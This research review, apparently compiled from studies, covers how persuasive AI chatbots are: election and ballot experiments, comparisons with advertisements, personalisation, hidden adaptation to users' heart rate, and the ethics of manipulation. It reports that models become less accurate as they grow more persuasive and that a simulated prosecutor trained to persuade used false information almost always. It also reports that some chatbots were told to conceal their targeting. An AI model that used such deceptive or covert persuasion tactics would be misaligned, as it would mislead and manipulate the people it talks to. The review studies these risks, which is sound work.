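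The American effect was probably smaller because voters already had firm opinions of both candidates. Lin and colleagues also tested a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 people without extreme views on it, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked to one arguing against it. The same system would therefore probably shift opinion more in an obscure referendum than in a presidential race.

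*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the American effect remained a month later, but that figure is uncertain. Lin and colleagues calculated it by measuring how much of each person's immediate change remained. They found 34 per cent, or 25 per cent if everyone who failed to return had gone back to their original view. A direct comparison of the two groups put the remaining gap in candidate preference at 26 per cent of the original, or about three-quarters of a point, which could not be distinguished from zero. Lin and colleagues' simulations showed that the direct comparison often misses effects that really last. This is a fair defence of their method, but the lasting effect is still about one point at most.

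The chatbots' claims were mostly accurate. Lin and colleagues checked them with an AI model they had validated against professional fact-checkers. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported the right-leaning candidate made more false claims, although every chatbot had instructions to stick to the facts. According to Waldron, politically balanced groups of laypeople confirmed the difference. Vargiu and Nai suspect that the models' knowledge is uneven. If so, instructions to be truthful cannot fully solve the problem.

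In the published review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (the draft title of the same paper), one referee doubted that a shift of 2 or 3 points would matter in a national election full of competing messages, and pointed out that the study had measured no real behaviour, such as turnout. Another worried that some of the shift might come from committed partisans moving from 100 to 98, which would change no votes. The two American groups did differ by 2 to 3 percentage points in how they said they would vote, which partly addresses this concern.

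### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. Comparing that estimate with the chatbot results is unreliable because the figures come from different people, questions and settings. A fair comparison would need to test advertisements and chatbots in the same experiment.

The first such comparison, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet against campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues and found them about equally persuasive. Some of the same researchers then tested newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), recruiting 19,145 people for two experiments on immigration and the minimum wage.

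An advertisement in favour of letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and four chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. These figures measure changes in the share of supporters, so they are not comparable with shifts in average opinion on a 0 to 100 scale.

The minimum-wage result is weaker because a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement, so the researchers used the advertisement's effect from their earlier study. That effect was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two samples. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, so their lead is 7.7 points with the adjustment and 3.9 without it.

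The second experiment compared only models and had no advertisement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8.

Chen and colleagues also found that telling models to argue from information made no difference overall. The instruction made Claude more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, so an operator could not assume that it would work on every model. Conversations with more named sources and figures were no more persuasive than others. These results fit badly with the idea that AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. But the result on sources and figures is only a correlation, and citing sources is not the same as making many claims, so these findings and the evidence for that idea can both be right.

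In the first experiment, the chatbot also had far more of the target's attention than the advertisement did. The typical conversation ran to seven turns, with 614 words from the chatbot, while the advertisement lasted a minute at most. The experiment therefore compared two things a campaign might buy, without holding exposure time equal.

### Why older studies found a tie

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) found that AI and people were about equally persuasive. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, AI's advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point, compared with AI's 8.2-point lead (about 0.33 standard deviations) over random laypeople in the later contest. An earlier analysis of 121 experiments,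 summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, also found rough parity, except that AI was worse at changing what people intended to do.

Hölbling and colleagues pooled studies that tested something different from the recent ones. Their search ended in May 2025, and five of their twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven of the twelve tested a single written message, which gives a model no chance to answer objections. The other five tested conversations, but these included the earlier advertisement study, which had found no clear difference in persuasiveness.

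One of the seven studies found a clear lead for AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a partner tried to talk them into a particular answer. Human partners were also paid if they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5 per cent of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, against 59.9 per cent when a person did. The AI's lead was larger when the promoted answer was wrong (45.7 against 35.4 per cent) than when it was right (88.6 against 85.1 per cent).

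Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the older results varied mainly with the model, the format and the topic, and that this is why newer models in live conversation now come out ahead. The meta-analysis only weakly supports this. None of the three factors was significant alone. A statistical model combining all three explained most of the variation, but it estimated five coefficients from only twelve results and implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which suggests that it was partly fitting noise.

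The newer experiments are better evidence of a real improvement. Claude 3.7 only matched campaign advertisements in early 2025, but later models beat them in a very similar set-up. In the contest with expert persuaders, the models also received instructions that had worked well in the earlier study of nearly 77,000 people, whereas many older studies had only asked for a persuasive message. The improvement probably comes from both better models and better use of them, and nobody has separated their effects.

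### Recruited people, a set topic and a certain conversation

Participants in all the conversation experiments had agreed to take part in a study, usually for pay. The researchers chose the topic, or at least the contest in which the AI had to take a side. Participants who started a study were almost certain to have a conversation, which is Simon's main reservation about such studies.

This affects the comparison with advertisements most. The average effect on all the voters a campaign approaches is the share who take part multiplied by the average effect on those who do. On the immigration question, the effect was 20.3 points for the chatbots and 13.5 for the advertisement. The chatbot does better across the group only if more than about two-thirds as many people complete the conversation as would watch the advertisement (13.5 ÷ 20.3 = 0.67). With the adjusted minimum-wage figures, the threshold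 is 43 per cent. An advertisement can play before a video whether or not the viewer wants it, but a chatbot conversation takes several minutes of typing. The people willing to do that may also be easier to persuade, or may already agree.

In the election experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes. This may have put them on their guard, and the AI might then be more persuasive with people who don't know this. It could equally have made them more willing to listen.

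Single conversations also don't show what happens when someone talks to the same system every day. Repeated conversations might renew an effect that otherwise fades, but in the quiz experiment the AI's influence weakened over ten questions while the human persuaders' did not. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts building relationships and capturing attention as part of persuasion. A 15-minute typed conversation between strangers tests very little of either. A doctor or friend whom the target already trusts may be much harder for AI to beat than a champion debater.

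## How much do profiling, emotional adaptation and optimisation add?

An adaptive influence system adds three things to an ordinary persuasive chatbot: a profile of the target, a way of responding to the target's mood, and optimisation against measured results. Few experiments change one of these alone, and part of the dispute over personalisation comes from comparisons that changed several things at once.

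### The largest comparison

In a study of nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its instructions, its training and its access to a profile. The table shows how many points each change added to the shift in opinion, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Change | Added shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | 3.50 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 (GPT-4o), 3.60 (GPT-4.5) |
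| Reward model choosing the replies of open models | 2.32 |
| Instruction to supply information, instead of a basic instruction | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (trend across models) | 1.59 |
| Reward model choosing the replies of commercial models | 0.63 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The researchers tried personalisation in three ways. They added the participant's initial rating and written explanation of it to the model's instructions. They trained models on conversations that included this material and nine other facts about the participant, such as age, party and trust in AI. They gave the same facts to the reward model. The average gain was small but probably real, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

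Knowing the target may still be useful. The models without a profile also held conversations, averaging seven turns, so the 0.43 points are what a profile adds to a system that can already ask the target questions.

Optimisation added more, at least for the open models. For commercial models, the reward model made no detectable difference in one study (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the next.

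Instructing models to supply facts and evidence was the easiest change to make and among the most effective, making them 27 per cent more persuasive. Moral reframing, which ties the argument to the target's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the target's views at length, both depend on attention to the individual, and both did worse than the basic instruction.

### More claims, and more false ones

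Hackenburg and colleagues think information explains much of this pattern. Across the eight instructions they tried, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75 per cent among commercial models.

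The extra claims are unlikely to explain the whole gain. The reward model led the open models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points they gained, so it was probably also picking better arguments. In later experiments by Chen and colleagues, an instruction to argue from information made GPT-5 less persuasive, so that instruction does not suit every model.

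An AI checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. Accuracy tended to be lower where persuasion was higher. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o got 62 per cent of its claims right, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one study and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older version but 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

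A model can become more accurate without becoming less persuasive. Training the open models on successful earlier conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same. Hackenburg and colleagues also told a model to use made-up information, and this did not make it more persuasive, so an operator who filtered out false claims would probably lose little persuasiveness.

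### The debate experiment and its correction

The best-known evidence that profiles matter more comes from a debating experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They gave 900 people a side to argue in a ten-minute online debate, on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each person debated either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

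With a profile of the participant, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2 per cent compared with human opponents who had no profile. That figure combines the effect of the profile with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Without a profile, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 per cent over the same human opponents. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the profile itself raised the odds by about 49 per cent.

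Salvi and colleagues originally reported that difference as statistically significant, but their *Author Correction* (2026) attributes that result to a calculation error. The plausible range runs from a decrease of 2.9 per cent to an increase of 127.6 per cent. They now say that the comparison cannot establish a benefit from personalisation, though the range still includes a large one. Human debaters given the same facts showed no detectable gain.

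Some researchers still cite the larger figure, 81.2 per cent, as if it measured the effect of personalisation. In October 2026, for example, Dalmiere and colleagues described it as a gain over a persuader without personal data. They gave personalised texts to all four model groups in their experiment, so it cannot show whether personalisation helped.

### Why other studies disagree

Studies of written messages also conflict. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT matched to readers' psychological profiles were more influential than non-personalised ones, across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants. But *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that messages GPT-4 fitted to readers' attributes were no more persuasive than untargeted ones,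 even though the model had instructions to hide the targeting. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither targeted nor interactive messages clearly beat a generic one.

These studies used different information to personalise. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz object that demographic facts are a poor basis for personalisation, because someone's age or party may have no bearing on how they think about a question. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) summarises their argument as saying that personality and moral values should work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept that their result does not rule this out. They tested one model with one way of instructing it, and they say the result may be a lower bound.

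It also matters which outcome a study measures. According to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), Matz and colleagues measured how persuasive readers found a message and what they were willing to pay or donate. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, 440 people, and then another 804, rated how persuasive they found real Facebook political advertisements. The match between an advertisement and the reader's openness to experience helped predict the ratings. But someone who already agrees with an advertisement can find it very persuasive without changing their mind.

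That study also compared better matches with worse ones, which can exaggerate the benefit of matching if a bad match makes a message less persuasive. In the donation experiments of *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals written for the wrong sort of person consistently raised less than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in one study but not in the other.

An operator who has to guess people's traits would therefore lose some of the benefit. Suppose a right guess adds one point and a wrong guess subtracts one. If the system puts 63 per cent of people on the correct side of the average, as a correlation of 0.40 implies, the average gain is 0.63 − 0.37 = 0.26 points. If a wrong guess subtracts two points, personalisation produces an average loss of 0.11 points (0.63 − 0.74 = −0.11).

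Many of the experiments are also too small to detect an effect the size of the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. Salvi and colleagues had about 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 groups, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations, or 8 points if opinions have a standard deviation of 25. The gain of 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found is nearly twenty times smaller. A small study that does find a significant effect is likely to overestimate it. Pooling the studies does not yet help, because only one study in the review by Hölbling and colleagues explicitly implemented personalisation.

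### Personal context and warmth

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that it is more useful for researchers to ask which method works best, and by how much, than whether personalisation can help, because a system with a profile can do everything that a system without one can, and more. This is right in principle, but a system told to use a profile will use it whether or not it helps. Two experiments from 2026 illustrate the difference.

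Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three unnamed drug companies as investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, using the same evidence with everyone. It tied its arguments to the circumstances of half the participants, such as their job, income or household. It also matched its style to the personality of half the participants, selected independently of the first half, for instance by using exclamation marks with extraverts.

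Personal context raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent. Average movement towards the AI's ranking rose from 0.98 to 1.48, out of a maximum of 4. Matching the style had no reliable effect. Neither form of personalisation detectably changed how likely people said they were to invest or how confident they felt. All three companies were reasonable choices, so a little persuasion may have been enough to reverse a ranking. People noticed the personal context and said that the AI had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct, so an operator or regulator who looked only at those ratings would have missed the effect.

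Yazan and colleagues found the opposite. They gave 407 people in the UK a fictional city's plan for flood barriers, along with experts' advice to set aside money for its risks. GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same prepared arguments in all four versions. In one, it explained them through the person's work, studies or hobbies. In another, it was warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. The third combined both approaches, and the fourth used neither.

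The plain version of the AI was the most persuasive. On a 0 to 100 scale of confidence in the experts, personal context alone made the AI 7.1 points less persuasive, and warmth alone 7.2 points less. With both, it was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain version, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither personal context nor warmth, alone or together, detectably changed decisions. In every group, between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. Every group talked to an AI, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have switched after reading the same arguments elsewhere.

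Both results make sense if personal facts persuade only when they bear on the decision. An investor's income and household affect how much risk is sensible, but an analogy with someone's hobby is irrelevant to a flood budget and makes the answer longer. Yazan and colleagues suggest that such padding may have diluted the arguments, or that tailoring and praise may have made the attempt to persuade more obvious, but they tested neither explanation.

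*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), which compares three exercise-coaching chatbots with different levels of empathy, provides evidence that warmth can help. The chatbot that followed a clinical approach to empathy did more to raise people's belief in their own ability and their intention to follow its advice, and participants did not always notice the difference in empathy. But an intention to exercise is weaker evidence than a change in how much people exercise. An empathetic manner is also different from detecting a change of mood and responding to it, as an adaptive influence system would.

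### Five days with a personalised adviser

Studies of single conversations could miss effects that build up as a chatbot learns more about someone. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot kept nothing from earlier days, another's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's received a summary of a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality.

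People in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful as the days passed, at about the same rate. Personalisation had no detectable effect on closeness, regret about sharing information or comfort with asking a chatbot for advice. It also did not make people accept more of the AI's impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

Personalisation's clearest effect was to make people less inclined to take the chatbot's advice after the first conversation, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the questionnaire group. The questionnaire group caught up over the following days. The memory chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, so the instruction to personalise may have caused that group's reluctance.

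Some exploratory results do suggest an effect. Disclosures of personal information, counted from what people typed, rose faster in the memory group, which also accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions. These results would matter to an operator building a profile, but they come from many tests that were not corrected for multiple comparisons. The trial is good evidence against a large general effect of personalisation on attachment or trust over five days. Because the chatbots had no position to promote, it is much weaker evidence about a system that uses what it remembers to sell something.

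### Heart rate and pupil size

The most direct test of hidden emotional adaptation is *Sensed but Not Told*. Twenty-four people wearing virtual reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of these, the model received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adjust its tone without mentioning the signals. The participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

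Before they knew, participants rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale (3.75 against 2.33). Across all conversations, adaptation was associated with an additional shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position, also on a seven-point scale (plausible range 0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and in 12 of 46 without it.

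After the disclosure, the adaptive chatbot's lead in the ratings shrank to 0.33 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Disclosure did not clearly reduce the shift in opinion. But it always came halfway through, so the researchers could not separate its effect from the effect of having a third or fourth conversation.

The experiment cannot show that the body signals made the difference, because the adaptive chatbot also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it, which the ordinary chatbot lacked. The adaptive chatbot also asked fewer questions, with a question mark in 68 per cent of its replies, compared with 92 per cent of the ordinary chatbot's. People may have found a more assertive chatbot more persuasive. A control group whose chatbot received the same instructions but somebody else's heart rate would help to show whether the signals mattered. The researchers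 did not test whether the model's guesses about emotions were correct.

### Optimising for actions

Nearly all of these results concern opinions or ratings, and what works on opinions may not work on behaviour. In the two petition experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, with 14,779 people, the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Instructing the AI to supply information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points.

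The most effective strategy, which raised it by 23.7 points, let the model choose during the conversation among all the other techniques, such as stirring emotion, asking for small commitments first or planning exactly when to act. This is closer to adaptation than any fixed instruction, but it did only modestly better than the best single technique, which produced a rise of 21.2 points. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and got signatures mainly from people who did. An operator who trains a system on signatures might therefore get one that mobilises supporters but converts few opponents.

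### The full combination

An estimate by Hackenburg and colleagues is the closest thing to a test of several ingredients together. They used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations whose mix of model, instructions, training and personalisation was predicted to be most persuasive. These conversations shifted opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, the shift was 26.5 points.

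The 500 conversations also averaged 22.1 checkable claims each, compared with the usual 5.6, and 29.7 per cent of these claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 per cent. That is six to seven inaccurate claims per conversation, up from about one. At 0.30 points per claim, the additional claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points. By this rough calculation, even the strongest combination gained more from the number of claims than from knowledge of the target.

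None of these systems read moods or learned from each new result. The diabetes trial and Meta's chatbot did learn from real people's behaviour, but neither tried to change opinions. The persuader in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* learned to handle different kinds of resistance, but faced only simulated targets. The courtroom trials simulated by Wei and colleagues give a reason to be careful when testing such adaptation on people. After training, the prosecutor's rate of using false information was 73 per cent against a neutral juror and nearly 100 per cent against a stubborn one.

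No published experiment has given real people a system that combines a profile, mood detection and learning from their behaviour, and then removed one component at a time. The separate estimates can't simply be added up, because the components can interact. In the flood-barrier experiment, the AI did about 7 points worse with either warmth or personal context alone, but 3.6 points worse with both, not 14.

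Interactions also take large samples to detect. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 1-point interaction between two ingredients takes about 78,000 people (16 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 1²), slightly more than took part in the entire study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Measuring opinions beforehand could reduce the number to about 28,000, but a university team would still struggle to recruit that many people for weeks of contact. Large platforms already have enough users, and could keep the results private.

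## Where does legitimate persuasion end and manipulation begin?

Whether an operator may use an adaptive influence system depends partly on how the system gets its results. A good argument and a guilt trip can both shift someone's opinion by ten points on a scale, and the size of the shift doesn't show which one produced it. The distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is easy to state, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it contentious in practice. Philosophers draw the line in several places, and they disagree about whether the kind of message such a system is likely to send counts as manipulation.

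### Four accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition covers stealth persuasion, such as a recipe assistant that slips in a case for a particular brand, but it does not easily account for manipulation that the target can see. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which a father tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, until guilt makes her cancel. Klenk adds the case of Zaire, an online marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt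 her decision not to have children.

Klenk also points out that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices. Whether the sender has manipulated anyone would then depend on how alert the target is, and the obvious remedy would be to educate the public instead of restraining the sender. Defining manipulation as influence that the sender tries to hide would avoid this problem, but it would still exclude the father's guilt trip.

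Robert Noggle explains manipulation in terms of mistakes, which can be false beliefs, attention to things that matter little to the choice, or emotions that do not fit the situation. On this account, the guilt trip is manipulation if the guilt is excessive, but someone has to decide what is excessive. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's account as influencer-centred, meaning that the influencer's own standards decide. In Barnhill's example, the father thinks his daughter ought to feel guilty, so by his standards he has not manipulated her. An AI system may have no standards of its own by which to judge its influence.

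Nagging is also hard to explain on Noggle's account, because it need not cause a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In 2025 Noggle proposed that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement. That fits some cases, but a person who books a vaccination only to stop the daily reminders may have correctly judged that ten minutes at a pharmacy is less trouble than another month of messages.

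Klenk holds that a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard to whether it will reveal any reasons that person has to do so. The test is whether the manipulator would have used the same method even if it revealed no such reasons. Klenk first called this carelessness, but *Rethinking Manipulation* uses "indifference" instead, because many manipulators plan very carefully. By this definition, parents who distract a toddler instead of explaining are also manipulating. Klenk accepts this because the definition does not make manipulation wrong in itself, but a further argument is then needed to show when it is wrong.

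In 2016 Cass Sunstein defined an action as manipulative to the extent that it fails to sufficiently engage the target's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Klenk quotes this definition and objects that plenty of harmless influence, such as dressing smartly for an interview, isn't meant to engage reflection. The definition therefore depends heavily on what "sufficiently" means. Sunstein has since doubted that any precise definition will capture the everyday idea. In 2025 he proposed a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, for which a rough definition would be enough.

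### A true argument chosen by a profile

Suppose the flu system writes to a 70-year-old woman that getting vaccinated would make her less likely to pass flu to her grandchildren. The claim is true, and she cares about protecting them. The system chose this argument because people with her profile book vaccinations more often after reading it, and she doesn't know the profile exists. The table applies the four accounts to this message and to the father's guilt trip.

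| Account | Is the guilt trip manipulation? | Is the grandchildren message manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No, the daughter can see it | Probably, since she cannot easily find out why she got it |
| Mistake (Noggle) | Yes, if the guilt is excessive by the father's own standards | Only if the sender means her to give it too much weight |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes, if he would have used guilt whether or not it showed her a reason to stay | Yes, if only bookings decided the choice |
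| Failure to engage reflection (Sunstein, 2016) | Yes, as far as guilt crowds out thought | No, if she has the time and facts to think it over |

Klenk's test depends on how the sender chose the message, which matters a great deal for an optimised system. In the earlier worked example, a system rewarded only for bookings told people that the vaccine had no side effects, because that false claim scored best. The same rule would pick the grandchildren message whenever that scored best, so the woman would get a true argument only by luck. A conscientious nurse who mentioned the woman's grandchildren would drop the point on learning that it was untrue. The operator can reduce the problem by also rewarding the system for accurate and relevant replies.

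Nobody at the health service thought of the grandchildren appeal, so it is hard to say who is manipulating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several answers. Manipulation might not require intention, or software might be unable to manipulate, or able to only in a looser sense. Or the blame might fall on designers who took too little care to prevent manipulation. This last answer suits adaptive influence systems best, because the operator decides what the system is rewarded for and can change it.

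A chatbot has to lead with some argument, but this does not show that choosing one deliberately does no harm, though a defender of the system could say it does. The encyclopedia rejects a similar defence of nudges using the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another, but this does not entitle a job applicant to shove a rival out of the door.

Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* that even rational persuasion can be wrong. They count persuasion as rational if the persuader brings someone to adopt an attitude only by giving reasons, the person adopts it because of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. It can be wrong if it interferes with the person's autonomy, leads them into a mistake, treats them as less than an equal, harms them, or comes from someone with no standing to interfere.

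Mitchell and Douglas discuss Claudia Mills's example of a politician who talks to conservative workers about jobs and to a gay and lesbian group about gay rights. The politician doesn't mention supporting gay rights to the workers, or planned cuts to AIDS research to the other group. Mills finds this acceptable because no speech can cover everything. Mitchell and Douglas reply that the politician leaves out whatever would lose votes, even if the audience cares about it a great deal. The grandchildren message would be wrong in the same way if the system left out a medical reason for the woman to see her doctor first.

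They also imagine Daphne, who knows that a shop is closed but wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him only true things, such as what the usual opening hours are and that it is a weekday. A fact-checker who rated each statement separately would find nothing wrong. AI persuaders can make dozens of claims in a conversation, so an operator could mislead people without a single false statement.

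Whether someone has standing to persuade another person depends on their relationship and the timing. A close friend may offer an opinion on whether someone should continue a pregnancy, but a stranger who argues the case uninvited oversteps, even with good reasons. Mitchell and Douglas describe a woman who wants to think the matter over alone before taking advice. Her online activity reveals her situation, and an algorithm shows her an influencer's arguments for one option. Profiling makes this wrong more likely because it can identify people who are undecided before they have asked anyone for help.

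In *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, Marin (2024) blames the online environment for making rational persuasion wrongful. In a private chat, though, the operator largely controls that environment too.

Choosing a true argument to suit the person, as good doctors often do, is not manipulation in itself. It becomes objectionable when the system leaves out facts that would change the person's mind, or would have used a bad argument just as readily.

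### Why a good result may not excuse the method

Process harm can occur without outcome harm. Suppose a woman books a vaccination because a message frightened her, the vaccine works and she never regrets it. If manipulation were wrong only because it harmed people, nobody could object to the message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few, if any, philosophers who think harm is the only thing that makes manipulation wrong.

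A more common position is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning there is always a reason against it but other reasons can outweigh that one. The encyclopedia's example is a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to return. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may be justified overall, but an honest approach that worked would have been better.

An operator therefore has to compare a manipulative message with the best honest one. In the worked example, the operator should credit the false claim with only the 900 bookings it added beyond the best honest message, not all 3,500. Many medical ethicists also hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent, so some of those 900 patients may not have properly agreed to the treatment.

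Philosophers disagree about why the method matters. One explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, but Sarah Buss objects that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that courtship would be impossible without some manipulation. Massimo Renzo's explanation, which fits the flu case better, is that a manipulator exploits the target's own reasoning to serve an end the manipulator has chosen, even if that end is the target's welfare. Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation is not typically bad, because it includes the small tricks people use to put one another at ease. But Cohen defines the word very broadly, and such tricks are a poor model for a system that frightens patients.

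Akbulut and colleagues add practical reasons for measuring process harm in their manipulation experiments. Researchers cannot ethically cause serious outcomes to study them, but they can observe a model's behaviour before its release. Small harms to individuals may also add up to a large harm to society. Researchers need to measure process harm and outcome harm separately, because the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

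### Does scale change the ethics?

Mitchell and Douglas think that the size, speed, connectivity and precision of online communication make wrongful persuasion more common or more serious, and that people online also say things they would hold back face to face. Several differences between a person who honestly urges a neighbour to support a policy and a system that does the same a million times support their view, though the two may seem equally permissible.

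When one neighbour tries to persuade another, each knows about as much about the other, and either can ask why the other cares. The operator of an automated persuasion system may have a profile of the target and records of a million earlier conversations, while the target doesn't know what is in the profile or what the operator's goal is.

Neighbours also disagree with each other. Suppose 1,000 persuaders each shift an audience of the same size by 5 points, and each picks a side by coin toss. Their efforts mostly cancel out, typically leaving a net shift of about 0.16 points across all the audiences combined (5 ÷ √1,000). If one operator directs all 1,000 towards the same side, the net shift is 5 points. Political parties also coordinate their canvassers, and rival systems could cancel each other out, so the concern is greatest where one operator has no rival of similar size.

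Opponents cannot rebut a private message they never see, as they could a public advertisement. Even when they can reply, rebuttal has limits. Mitchell and Douglas cite a study in which a petition supposedly signed by 31,000 scientists lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus on climate change. When participants also learned that 97 per cent of climate experts accept human-caused climate change, the two messages cancelled out, so the rebuttal prevented the fall but did not raise estimates, even though it was much stronger evidence than the petition.

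Nagging also takes time and uses up goodwill, which limits how much pressure a human persuader can apply. Software can send a tenth reminder as easily as the first. Michael Cholbi suggests that wearing down someone's resistance can lead them to form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. But fatigue limits honest persuaders too, and a system that answers a worried patient's twentieth question is doing something good.

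All of this gives the operator a power that no neighbour has. That power can be objectionable even if every message passes the tests above, though it doesn't make an honest message manipulative.

### Arguments for hire and mutually beneficial deals

McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, asks what would be wrong with persuasive AI that gave only genuine arguments. McKenna sees nothing irrational in changing one's mind for good reasons supplied by a machine. AI makes mistakes, but so do people, and well-informed friends are scarce. McKenna is less sure about a worry drawn from John Stuart Mill, that a society relying on AI summaries would hold opinions nobody could defend. The change may be momentous, but no one has explained step by step how people would lose the ability to argue for themselves.

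McKenna's main concern is that the few companies that can afford to build leading AI models could flood public debate with arguments for whatever they favour. Public debate relies on what McKenna calls a marketplace of arguments, where people find the main considerations on each side. AI will argue for any side without being committed to it, like the ancient Sophists, who sold their skill in argument. This lack of commitment is not so bad by itself, since people with a stake in the outcome have a motive to lie, but it becomes dangerous when combined with the scale at which AI can argue and the high cost of building leading models.

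McKenna wrote when AI seemed about as persuasive as people, and thought human wariness might stop it from becoming more so. Newer models have beaten champion debaters, which makes the concern more pressing. The claim about the few companies now looks weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a small, freely available model with a reward model matched a version of GPT-4o. More operators can produce arguments than McKenna assumed, though few control a platform that reaches millions of people.

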